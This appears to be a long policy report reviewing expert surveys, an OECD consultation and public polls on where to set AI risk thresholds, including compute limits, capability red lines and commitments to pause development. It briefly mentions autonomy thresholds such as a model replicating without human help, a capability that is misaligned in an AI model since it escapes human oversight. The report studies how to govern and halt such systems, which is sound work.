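| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
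| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 |

These gaps suggest that people in the private sector were less willing to accept outside scrutiny and more confident in evaluations, which companies often run themselves. That could reflect their commercial interests. It could also reflect experience, since people who build or test models may have good reasons to think training compute is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

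The private sector's average response on using training compute to select systems for scrutiny was -0.167, which is close to neutral, though Schuett and colleagues write that the sector "tended to disagree". The private sector agreed with notifying a public body, but less strongly than the others did. The statement on open models, whose weights are broadly available, didn't specify whether their thresholds should be stricter or looser. People who want stricter thresholds because a developer can't recall an open model after releasing it could agree with the statement, and so could people who want looser ones to protect open research. The gap between groups on this statement therefore doesn't show which policy either group preferred.

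The groups were also small. Only about 25 people said they worked in the private sector, and the averages suggest that the comparison used either 12 or 24 of them. For example, an average of -0.083 is a total of -1 divided by 12, or -2 divided by 24. The averages for the other respondents fit a group of 33 or 66. The width of the published confidence intervals fits the smaller groups better. If the private-sector group had only 12 people, two of them could have changed its average on training compute from -0.167 to 0.167 by switching from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree".

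The paper's confidence interval for the statement on training compute contains an error. The difference between the groups is -0.955, but the interval is given as -0.148 to -0.43, which doesn't include that value. The other four intervals are centred on their differences. If this one is too, its lower bound should be -1.48, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The corrected interval still excludes zero.

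The number of comparisons is also a problem, but some of the five differences the paper lists are probably real among the people compared. With 98 statements and 95% intervals, about five intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the two groups had identical views. If the paper used 95% intervals, though, each of the five gaps is at least three times its standard error, and 98 comparisons between groups with identical views would usually produce no gap that large. The exact sizes of the gaps are less trustworthy, because picking out the largest of many gaps tends to exaggerate them, and a few people with unusual views could have affected several statements at once.

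Even a real difference might not apply to the companies that build frontier models. The named respondents include people from large technology companies, the consultancy PwC and small AI firms. Someone at a firm that buys AI models may have very different interests from someone at a firm that trains them.

### Are thresholds the wrong tool?

Some participants questioned whether thresholds are appropriate for governing advanced AI, given how hard they are to set and measure. The survey can't show how common this view was, because none of its statements covered whether thresholds are a good idea or which problems they suit. Respondents could reject each type of threshold, but they couldn't say they preferred another approach, such as making companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

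The survey's framing may have discouraged other views as well. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking about training compute and capabilities may have suggested that thresholds should focus on properties of the model. Some participants objected that such a focus leaves out risks from larger systems built around a model, or from several AI systems interacting. A few thought the survey assumed that more capable AI is always more dangerous. Four found its fixed answers too restrictive for people who disagreed with its assumptions. All of these participants could explain their views in written comments, but the comments don't affect the averages.

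However, respondents agreed that there should be thresholds based on other factors, such as who uses a system and how the developer releases it (M = 0.94). This score is much higher than the one for training compute, so the focus on models evidently didn't stop people from supporting alternatives that the survey offered.

Even some of the popular statements were ambiguous. Schuett and colleagues note that people may have understood "thresholds should be enforceable" to mean either that a threshold should be precise enough for an authority to enforce, or that governments should create the legal powers to enforce it. Someone who wants precise voluntary thresholds could agree with the first meaning and reject the second.

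When the survey team presented early results to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024, participants wanted more thought about when thresholds are appropriate, if at all, a question the survey had left out. They suggested that a threshold might make sense where risk rises substantially above a certain value, and gave vehicle speed limits as an example. They also wanted thresholds to take account of the specific application and sector. The meeting's rules kept comments anonymous, and the published summary doesn't include how many people held each view.

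The comparison with speed limits also shows that a limit can be useful even if danger doesn't suddenly jump there. A car at 60 km/h has 44% more kinetic energy than the same car at 50, and the energy keeps growing smoothly as the car goes faster. Speed limits work because speed is closely related to harm, and drivers and police can both measure it. A threshold for AI could work the same way, but it would need a measure that is both easy to check and closely tied to harm. Neither training compute nor risk estimates meet both conditions. Some experts at the meeting similarly described a significant gap between what people know how to measure and what they would like to measure.

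Some experts also distinguished between how much risk to tolerate, which is a question of values, and how much risk there is, which researchers can study empirically. Better measurements could help with disputes about training compute by showing how well it predicts dangerous capabilities. The survey's statement on strict rules involved both questions, since answers could depend on how much people trusted risk estimates and whether they would rather block a safe model or release a dangerous one.

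The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is more favourable. The Forum, an industry body, calls thresholds "an essential element" of safety frameworks because they indicate in advance when a potential risk requires a response. That is an advantage over deciding after a company has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it. But the Forum is describing the approach that the industry has already adopted, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the approach is better than the alternatives.

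The programme for the OECD's February 2025 session in Paris, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, includes a panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The survey had closed by then, so its respondents had no chance to answer that question.

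## Who answered the OECD's public consultation, and what has the wider public said?

The OECD invited anyone to answer its public consultation, but many of the 45 participants were specialists. Polls of ordinary citizens mostly measure how worried people are about AI. One Australian survey also asked people about the risks they would accept.

### How the consultation worked

The OECD opened the consultation on 26 July 2024, promoted it by email and on LinkedIn, and moved the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. It wanted to hear views that the expert survey's fixed statements might have missed. In its *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024), the OECD asked six open questions:

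1. Which publications on AI risk thresholds have you found useful?
2. How appropriate are thresholds based on computing power?
3. Would other types of threshold be valuable, and which ones?
4. How can governments or companies set specific thresholds and measure systems against them?
5. What requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold?
6. What else should the OECD and its partners keep in mind?

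The OECD set the consultation up as a public discussion and encouraged participants to respond to each other, so later participants could have read earlier comments. Participants logged in with an account from a company such as Google or Microsoft, or signed up for the comment service Disqus. They could write as much as they liked and did not have to name a level of risk.

Two policy analysts turned the comments into numbers. They drafted a list of topics, labelled the comments separately, and met to merge similar labels. Finally, they checked how well their labels matched and settled the remaining differences. Schuett and colleagues don't report how often the analysts agreed before that last step.

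### Many participants were specialists

The published list of participants has 47 entries, two more than the paper's count of 45. It includes two anonymous participants, although the paper mentions only one anonymous submission. Two other people on the list signed the same letter.

At least 12 of the 47 entries belong to people or organisations that work on AI research or policy. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the expert group for which the OECD launched the consultation. Tereza Zoumpalova, who had co-written a paper on red lines by 2025, and Peter Slattery, who had co-written one on mitigations, also took part. The consultation was evidently open to people outside the field, since one participant signed up as "Herp Derpingson".

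Four people are listed as participants in both the consultation and the expert survey: Bengio, Lennart Heim, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Tom David. Schuett and colleagues count only three.

Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources. The paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, one of whom also led the OECD survey, received the most recommendations (11). A paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler in favour of training compute thresholds received 8, and one by Sara Hooker against them received 7. Heim and Hooker both answered the consultation. The consultation therefore drew on much the same small group of researchers as the survey and the literature, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

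### What participants wrote about training compute

| Remark about training compute thresholds | Participants |
|---|---|
| Useful for evaluating systems early, because compute is a proxy for capabilities | 19 |
| Quantifiable | 12 |
| Enforceable | 6 |
| An imperfect proxy for risk | 25 |
| Quickly outdated | 14 |
| Could reduce oversight | 4 |
| Should complement other thresholds | 26 |
| Sufficient on their own | 3 |
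| Strongly opposed | 4 |

The analysts could give each participant only one label for their view of how compute thresholds should relate to other types, so the last three rows probably describe 33 different people. Of these, 26 (79%) wanted compute thresholds alongside others. The remaining 12 participants apparently took no position.

One supporter pointed out that training compute is expensive, so a compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply and spares small ones. A critic said that a fixed threshold could be too low, leaving regulators with too many models to deal with each year, or so high that it misses models that already cause harm and becomes "a decorative measure". Participants also noted that laws and bills used different numbers. The EU's threshold was 10²⁵ operations, for example, while the threshold in a US executive order, since rescinded, was 10²⁶.

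### Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds, and Hooker's against

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training compute thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should look at. It correlates with a model's capabilities, and so with its risks. A company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's dangerous capabilities until the model exists. Outsiders can also verify it.

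Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use a compute threshold only to decide which companies must notify the regulator and test their models further. The test results would then determine which mitigations are needed. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

Hooker (2024), in *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy*, argues that compute thresholds as currently implemented are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She says the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can improve a model with better data, or by using more compute when it answers questions, which doesn't count towards its training total. She also thinks people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will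 emerge at which scale. If they can't predict this, it is hard to justify setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than elsewhere.

Hooker also observed that no model in use in mid-2024 exceeded the US threshold. She concluded that the rule addressed possible dangers from future models and did little about harm from models already in use. She would prefer thresholds that change with the technology and combine compute with other measures of risk.

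Neither paper supports using compute alone, so the 26 participants who wanted compute thresholds used alongside other thresholds could have agreed with much of both. The main disagreement is about how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss. A company whose large but harmless model is caught by the threshold has to run some unnecessary tests, whereas a small but dangerous model that the threshold misses might not be examined by anyone.

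Suppose that five out of 200 new models are dangerous and that a compute threshold selects the 20 largest, including four of the dangerous ones. Regulators would find most of the dangerous models by testing a tenth of the total, which supports Heim and Koessler. If two years later developers could build equally dangerous models with far less compute, the same threshold might catch only one in five of the dangerous models. Regulators would still be testing 20 models but would miss most of the dangerous ones, as Hooker fears. How useful a compute threshold is therefore depends on how closely compute tracks danger at the time, which regulators can only learn by also testing some models below the threshold.

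### Other thresholds, and what should follow

Asked about alternatives, 19 participants brought up capability thresholds, and 14 suggested basing thresholds on how a system is deployed and how many people it reaches. Unlike a threshold based only on the model, this could distinguish a small trial from a product with millions of users, even if both use the same model. Thirteen participants discussed risk thresholds, and 11 wanted thresholds for autonomy, such as the ability to replicate without human help. Five suggested an economic threshold, based on the value that AI adds by automating research and development.

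Some participants doubted that risk thresholds were practical. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. Another participant, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, has since worked on that problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that under current methods, testing is selective, assumptions go undocumented, and there is often no serious attempt to assess the possible paths from an AI system to harm. It proposes a framework for assessing those paths. Such a framework can make an estimate easier to examine and criticise, but it can't make up for missing data.

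For systems that exceed a threshold, 15 participants wanted continuous monitoring and testing, 13 wanted accountability or liability requirements, and 10 wanted companies to provide detailed mitigations. Liability is a good example of what an open consultation can add, because none of the 98 statements in the expert survey covered it. A company that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to be careful even if the model stays just below every threshold.

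Participants had fewer ideas about how to choose a level. They recommended expert assessment (12), scenario planning (10), public consultation (8) and existing standards from areas such as data protection and healthcare (8). These provide information or opinions, but a regulator that used all four would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### An industry letter and a civil-society proposal

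Some submissions contained little that the analysts could count. *Comments of ACT* is a short letter from ACT | The App Association, a global trade association for small technology companies. The association supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and urges the OECD to align with its AI policy principles and with a second document it wrote on healthcare AI. The second document defines the roles of developers, distributors, users and others so that they can share responsibility for safety. The letter proposes no threshold and takes no position on compute, but it raises the issue of who is responsible when one company builds a model and another turns it into a product. This matters to small firms that rely on other companies' models.

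Civil-society groups took part too, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The International Center for Future Generations, also a civil-society group, makes a more detailed argument in *AI risk thresholds*, which is a set of recommendations for the Paris summit, not a reply to the consultation. It asks governments to set interim risk thresholds and commit to updating them. It concedes that AI safety is less mature than fields where thresholds rest on scientific and experimental evidence. But because AI is advancing so quickly, it thinks reasonable, imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting. In its longer report, *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, it argues that thresholds could prevent excessively risky systems while still letting society benefit from safe ones.

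The case for interim thresholds is strongest where waiting could allow irreversible harm. But a temporary threshold could be hard to change once companies have built their plans around it, so the commitment to update it matters as much as the first threshold. If regulators set it too high and never lower it, companies could use the official limit to justify risks that nobody had carefully considered.

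### Why the counts don't measure opinion

In the expert survey, at least 78% of those who gave an opinion supported external verification. In the consultation, only three participants named external verifiability as an advantage of compute thresholds, and only five called for third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. Most of the gap probably arose because the survey asked everyone about outside checks, whereas the consultation only recorded people who thought to mention them. The consultation's counts can therefore be misleading as a measure of support, since participants who didn't mention verification may have supported or opposed it.

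The counts also can't simply be compared with each other. The 19 people who called compute a useful early proxy could all be among the 25 who called it an imperfect proxy for risk, since compute can be both, as Heim and Koessler argue. The OECD also asked a question about compute but none specifically about capabilities, which gave everyone a reason to comment on compute.

People who dislike a proposal may also be more likely to respond than people who find it acceptable, and nobody knows how many people saw the consultation and didn't answer. A bigger turnout would not fix this, because if 4,500 people had responded because they already had strong views, the percentages would look more precise but would be no more representative.

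The counts are more useful for the arguments they list. For example, only one participant commented that interactions between AI systems might produce behaviour that tests on one system miss, but a policymaker can still learn from that comment.

### Most polls measure worry or belief

Pollsters can reach a broader public than the OECD did, but they have mostly asked how likely people think a catastrophe is. To find a threshold, they would have to ask what likelihood of catastrophe would make people want to stop AI development.

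*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a survey about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. An estimated 58% of US adults supported the statement and 22% opposed it. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 1%, but half the population would have put it above roughly 15%. Yet 68% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's possible negative effects. Such high estimates are hard to reconcile with so little worry, so many of them may have been rough ways of saying "it could happen".

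The format of a survey question can also prevent people from giving probabilities as small as those regulators use. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade or two. They answered on a slider that ran from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point and was initially set to 0%. Somebody who believed the chance was one in 10,000 had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is 100 times their estimate.

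The same questionnaire asked whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow it down or pause indefinitely. None of these options specified a level of risk. Researchers could compare people's answers to the two questions to estimate how likely people have to think extinction is before they favour a slowdown. But this would be an indirect measure, since people may also want to slow AI down because they worry about jobs or privacy.

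Australian polls have the same limitation. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports on the 2024 edition of a national survey, in which about one in three people considered it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction in the next 50 years. They ranked AI as the third most likely cause, after nuclear war and climate change.

The polling company Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 Australian adults by text message in early October 2025. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Respondents could agree whether they thought the risk was one in a million or one in two, so the poll doesn't measure how large they think the risk is or how much risk they would accept.

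### What risk would Australians accept?

The 2025 edition of the Australian survey, which had 933 respondents, came closer to asking for a threshold. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist who helped run the survey, summarises the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) and uses them to argue for stronger regulation. His article paraphrases the questions and doesn't give their exact wording.

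Ninety-four percent of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. That figure describes past safety, whereas the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is a standard for designing aircraft. Those respondents may not have had either number in mind. "Expect" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either predict or demand.

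Noetel compares this expectation with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000. AI isn't killing that many people now, so the comparison evidently spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster evenly over many years. Over 75 years, that adds up to 45 million deaths, the expected toll from a 2% chance of an event that kills about 28% of the world's eight billion people. The factor of 4,000 is much less certain than the 150 deaths because it depends heavily on forecasts that nobody can check against past catastrophes.

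Two other questions asked people to weigh risks against benefits:

- **Delay.** 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority also supported delays of 50 years.
- **Benefits.** Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The answers about delay show that most people would give up ten years of progress to make AI ten times safer, but not that they consider a 0.5% risk acceptable, since they might want to wait even longer. The question about benefits is closer to a threshold question because it pairs a specific risk with the benefits of taking it. If the other half accepted that trade-off, the typical respondent's limit was around 1%, at least for benefits that large.

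A limit of 1% is hard to reconcile with the expectation of aviation-level safety. A 1% chance of a single catastrophe is 300,000 times as large as a passenger's 1 in 30 million risk on a single flight, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If everyone answered both questions, and everyone who didn't reject the 1% risk accepted it, then at least 44% of respondents both accepted that risk and expected aviation-level safety.

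One explanation is that people accept more danger when they get something valuable in return, as they should under a cost-benefit analysis. Another is that most people have no fixed limit and respond to whatever comparison the question suggests. A regulator who relied on the aviation question would set a far stricter threshold than one who relied on the question about benefits. Before using either, the regulator would need to know how much the answers change when researchers vary the size of the benefit, the length of the delay or how they present the probability.

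The survey is better evidence of the direction people want policy to take. When forced to choose, 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 72% put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. The OECD's experts, a very different sample, seem to agree on that point, since they rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone.

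### Asking people after they have deliberated

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls for democratic deliberation on acceptable levels of harm to human life. According to the OECD's summary of its workshop with the UK AI Security Institute during the Paris summit, participants also wanted the public to be continuously involved in setting thresholds, alongside governments, developers, academics and civil society.

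Before the Paris summit of February 2025, its organisers asked citizens how AI could serve the public good, inviting them to propose ideas on the online platform Make.org and vote on other people's. The question wasn't about risk thresholds, so the votes can show which policies are popular, but not how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits.

A deliberative poll could address some of the problems in the Australian survey. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A citizens' assembly also recruits people by lottery, but its members usually meet for longer and write joint recommendations. If a participant in either setting wanted aviation-level safety but would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a cure for climate change,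 a moderator could point out that the two answers imply very different limits. The participant could then revise one of them or explain why the benefits justify the difference.

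## What do expert surveys on safety practices say about thresholds?

In a 2023 survey on AI safety practices, 92% of the experts agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a 2024 survey of another group of experts, 78% thought that limits triggering an immediate halt would reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only 51% thought so for effects on democracy. Neither group had to say what level of danger should trigger a pause or halt.

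### Fifty statements about what laboratories should do

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ran the survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a year before the Seoul commitments. Jonas Schuett later led the OECD survey, which used the same five-point scale, so M means the same in both.

The team invited 92 experts, and the 51 who replied (55.4%) rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The survey used this term for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for companies doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

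| AGI labs should… | Agreed | Strongly agreed | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 92.2% | 1.90 |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 1.88 |
| Commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 84.3% | 1.80 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% | 1.61 |
| Register training runs above a certain size with a state body | 78.4% | 37.3% | 1.06 |
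| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 56.8% | 21.6% | 0.64 |

All 51 respondents answered the first five statements, and 37 answered the last, which was optional.

Support for pausing looks less remarkable compared with the other results. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and all but one of the 50 statements won a majority. Pausing ranked 16th. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues suspect that fewer people would have agreed if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. Respondents also worked quickly. Half finished within 11 minutes, which allows about 22 seconds per statement for someone who answered only the 30 compulsory ones.

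### How dangerous is "sufficiently dangerous"?

The statement on pausing contains a threshold but doesn't specify its level. Experts could strongly agree with it whether they might pause when a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen or wait until it can help specialists design a new one. It would also be odd to reject the statement, since a capability that didn't justify a pause would presumably not be "sufficiently" dangerous.

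A capability threshold, by contrast, might be set too low, which probably explains some of the weaker support for pausing in the OECD survey.

Registering large training runs also requires a threshold (an amount of training compute), which the statement didn't give. When 21 of the invited experts met for an online workshop on 5 May 2023, the open questions they raised included how to define thresholds and adjust them over time.

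Some other statements dealt more directly with acceptable risk. Of the 51 respondents, 44 agreed that laboratories should publish their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, including how much risk they are willing to take. Of the 37 who answered an optional statement, 32 agreed that laboratories should publish their internal risk assessments and justify accepting the risk that remains. These practices would let outsiders see and criticise a laboratory's limit, but a laboratory could follow both and still accept far more risk than the public would.

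Respondents could also suggest practices missing from the list. Their suggestions included citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable and "red lines" that laboratories would set out in advance.

### Did laboratory employees see pausing differently?

Employees of AGI laboratories supported pausing less strongly (M = 1.36) than academics and people from civil society (1.91 for each group). Given the published averages, all 22 people in the latter two groups must have agreed, 20 of them strongly, so the two respondents who disagreed must both have worked at laboratories. At least 21 of the 25 laboratory employees still agreed.

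The gap of 0.55 is about two and a half times its standard error, which would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if it were the only comparison. But the team compared the groups on all 50 statements and found no significant difference on any of them after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Laboratory employees were also less supportive of involving governments. Their average score for notifying a state body before deployment was 0.55, compared with 1.23 for academics and civil society combined. For registering large training runs, the averages were 0.87 and 1.32. But laboratory employees don't seem to have objected to restraint in general. They were more supportive than the others of letting researchers from rival laboratories examine a model before its release (1.22 against 0.25) and of avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.89 against 0.42).

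Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, a summary of the results, conclude that the experts closest to the technology agreed most with the practices overall. They report averages of 1.54 for laboratories, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Their table of results for individual statements doesn't fit this. Averaging its 50 rows gives about 1.42 for laboratories, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academia, so academics and laboratory employees were practically level. (The size of the two smaller groups is also uncertain: the table gives 11 people in each, and the text 13.)

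The lab employees in this sample may not be typical of their companies, because the team looked for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, not for product managers or executives. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI. The survey is therefore better evidence that safety specialists at these companies supported pausing than that the companies did.

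### Would a limit that forces a halt reduce risk?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked about thresholds more directly in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They had 76 experts rate how effectively each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk. All were measures that a regulator could require of companies with large general-purpose models, and one was "intolerable risk thresholds".

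Under this measure as described, a third party, such as a regulator or a standards organisation, would set "red-line" thresholds for risk or capability. Companies would monitor their models against these thresholds and make technical, legal and organisational preparations to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one.

| Area of risk | Strongly agreed | Somewhat agreed | Total | Place among the 27 measures |
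|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 50.0% | 27.6% | 78% | 9th |
| Disruption of critical sectors, such as digital infrastructure | 46.1% | 26.3% | 72% | 8th |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 32.9% | 21.1% | 54% | 16th |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 28.9% | 22.4% | 51% | 16th |

The places are those in the published charts, and some are ties. For democratic processes, three other measures had exactly the same total.

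The people who favoured thresholds often favoured them strongly. In each of the first two areas, only two measures received a larger share of "strongly agree" answers than thresholds did. In both areas, one of those two was reporting safety incidents, the most popular measure in the survey.

Experts also picked the combination of ten measures they thought would reduce risk most. Intolerable risk thresholds ranked seventh, appearing in 45% of these combinations. Outside audits before deployment ranked first, at 64%. Judging by the chart, about 16 of the 29 AI safety specialists picked thresholds, compared with 18 of the 47 experts in other fields, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

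Uuk and colleagues include thresholds among eight priority measures, each of which more than half of the experts rated as effective in every area. Thresholds only just qualified. If one fewer expert had rated them as effective for democratic processes, the figure would have been exactly 50%.

### Are such thresholds technically feasible?

Uuk and colleagues report that 97% of the experts considered the measure technically feasible. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The experts could choose "not feasible" instead of rating a measure, and the paper counts everyone else as considering it feasible, including those who answered "I don't know".

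The percentages are probably shares of answers, not of experts. For two of the other measures, 0.7% of respondents reportedly chose "not feasible", but 0.7% of 76 people is less than one person. All the published figures fit a total of 300 answers, or four each from 75 experts. If so, the 3% for thresholds represents nine answers, which could have come from as few as three people.

"Feasible" also had a narrow meaning. Experts were supposed to choose "not feasible" if the science wasn't mature enough for companies to implement a measure robustly. When asked about the problems of setting thresholds, the OECD's respondents agreed that evaluations are limited and that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking. An expert could believe all of this and still think a crude threshold is possible.

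### The experts' reasons

The experts could explain their ratings in writing, and their comments came to about 120 pages. The team used the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to help find patterns and shorten summaries, which people then checked. The published summaries attribute views to "several" or "multiple" experts, without giving numbers.

Supporters thought thresholds could help most with weapons and infrastructure. They stressed third-party evaluation and legal definitions of the red lines. Some thought thresholds could build useful norms and procedures inside companies even if no model ever crossed one.

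Several experts found it hard to see how anyone would define a threshold for bias or harm to democracy. Evaluators can test whether a model gives novices working instructions for a dangerous step in making a weapon. Harm to an election, by contrast, may come from millions of small interactions, none dangerous on its own, so there may be no point at which a halt is clearly warranted. This difficulty is consistent with the drop from 78% to 51%.

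Others doubted that companies would stop, given pressure from competitors. Individual experts worried that thresholds could become a box-ticking exercise or be hard to apply to open models. One suggested that the AI systems most useful for attack might also be the best for defence, so a halt could deprive defenders of them.

Some experts doubted that companies would stop, even though Uuk and colleagues asked everyone to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator was watching. Under those conditions, a company would have to stop. These experts evidently didn't set aside their doubts about enforcement, at least when writing comments, so their ratings may be lower than the instructions called for.

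Thresholds did even better in an earlier pilot. In June 2024, 15 people due to attend a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, rated 37 measures, and intolerable risk thresholds are listed first among the highest-rated. The pilot's description of thresholds didn't mention a third party. One participant wrote that they would be "Effective if identified by legitimate 3rd parties", and the main survey specified that a third party would set them. Another participant considered outside audits powerful only if somebody has defined acceptable risk and models that fail are kept off the market. On that view, the most popular measures in both surveys depend on a threshold. Without one, an auditor can describe what a model can do, but the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

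### An effective measure may not be a desirable one

Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who rate a measure as effective do not necessarily support adopting it. The survey covered risk reduction but not costs. For example, most experts could agree that closing every AI company would reduce the risk from new models, but still not want it to happen.

People can also support a measure without expecting it to prevent harm by itself, as one that appeared in both surveys suggests. In 2023, 78% of respondents agreed that laboratories should register training runs above a certain size with a state body. When Uuk and colleagues asked about nearly the same measure, between 32% and 46% of their experts thought it would effectively reduce risk, depending on the area. It ranked last of the 27 measures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two samples differed, but the comments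 suggest another reason for the gap. Some experts wrote that registration may not reduce risk directly unless a government has the power to intervene. People can still support it because it gives a government information.

A threshold does little good if it is set at the wrong level, but experts told to assume competent execution could reasonably assume that the regulator had chosen a sensible level. The survey therefore measured how much good they thought a well-set threshold would do, and left out the problem of setting it. Uuk and colleagues list defining intolerable risk thresholds as a task for future research.

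Respondents to the OECD survey weren't asked for a level either, but they did give preferences, including who should set thresholds and what should happen after a breach. The results can't be compared directly with the 78%, because an expert might think a mandatory halt would work very well against biological weapons and still prefer a rule that lets a company continue once it has added safeguards.

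The measure also combined outside control of the threshold with an immediate halt. The OECD's respondents rejected thresholds set by companies alone, so some of the support may have been for outside control. The ratings don't show how experts would have judged the same halt at a threshold set by the company, or an outside threshold that led only to more testing.

### Who answered

| | 2023 survey | Uuk and colleagues | OECD survey |
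|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | April–May 2023 | August 2024 | September–October 2024 |
| Invited | 92 | 303 | 379 |
| Took part | 51 (55.4%) | 76 (25%) | 166 (43.8%) |
| From industry | 49%, all at AGI labs | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| From academia | 22–25% | 40.8% | 25.9% |
| From non-profits or civil society | 22–25% | 39.5% | 20.7% |

The percentages by sector for the OECD survey describe the people who finished it.

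Six respondents (7.9%) in the survey by Uuk and colleagues came from industry. The team had invited about 52 people from industry, so roughly one in nine took part, compared with more than a quarter of the invited academics and people from non-profits. The team acknowledges that it may have missed practical knowledge about whether companies could implement the measures, and that the people who answered may have been more worried about AI than those who didn't.

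More respondents from industry would probably not have reversed the result for weapons. If seven more had taken part, bringing industry close to its share of the invitations, and all seven had rejected thresholds, agreement would have fallen from 78% to 71% for weapons and from 51% to 47% for democratic processes. The claim that a majority considered thresholds effective in every area therefore depends on who replied.

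A further 29 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and the team discarded their answers. The survey was long and went out during the August holidays. It asked everyone to rate all four areas, so a specialist in biological weapons also judged how well thresholds would protect elections. One advantage over the 2023 survey was that more than 60% of respondents specialised in something other than AI safety, such as critical infrastructure or discrimination.

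The surveys were not fully independent. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the one by Uuk and colleagues, and Schuett reviewed the Uuk paper. Three people are named as respondents to both surveys. One of them, Anthony Barrett, was also lead author of a document the team used to describe intolerable risk thresholds. Lennart Heim, another co-author of the 2023 paper, answered both the survey by Uuk and colleagues and the OECD's.

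### Has opinion moved?

Differences in wording and respondents make it hard to tell whether expert support for pausing fell between the 2023 survey, where it averaged 1.61, and the OECD survey of late 2024, where it averaged 0.83. The 2023 respondents, many of them AGI safety specialists, rated pausing at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, while the OECD respondents came from a broader policy network and rated pausing at capability thresholds. In the same OECD survey, pausing at a red line averaged 1.27, so the wording alone moved the average by 0.44, more than half of the difference between the two surveys.

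To measure a change in opinion, researchers would have to ask a comparable group about the same statement again. The 2023 survey would be worth repeating because the team published its questions and full counts of the answers. Researchers could also improve it by adding a few specific cases, such as a model that doubles a novice's chance of completing one step towards a biological weapon, and asking in which cases a company should stop.

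*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety frameworks, partly on whether a company commits to pausing development when its safeguards fall short of the required level. One company had promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not "sufficiently mitigate". The evaluators called this a clear commitment but gave it only 25%. They wanted the company to tie the promise to definite thresholds for its safeguards, so that nobody could dispute when a pause was due, and also suggested developing a procedure for pausing.

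## Which intolerable-risk thresholds did the Berkeley report propose?

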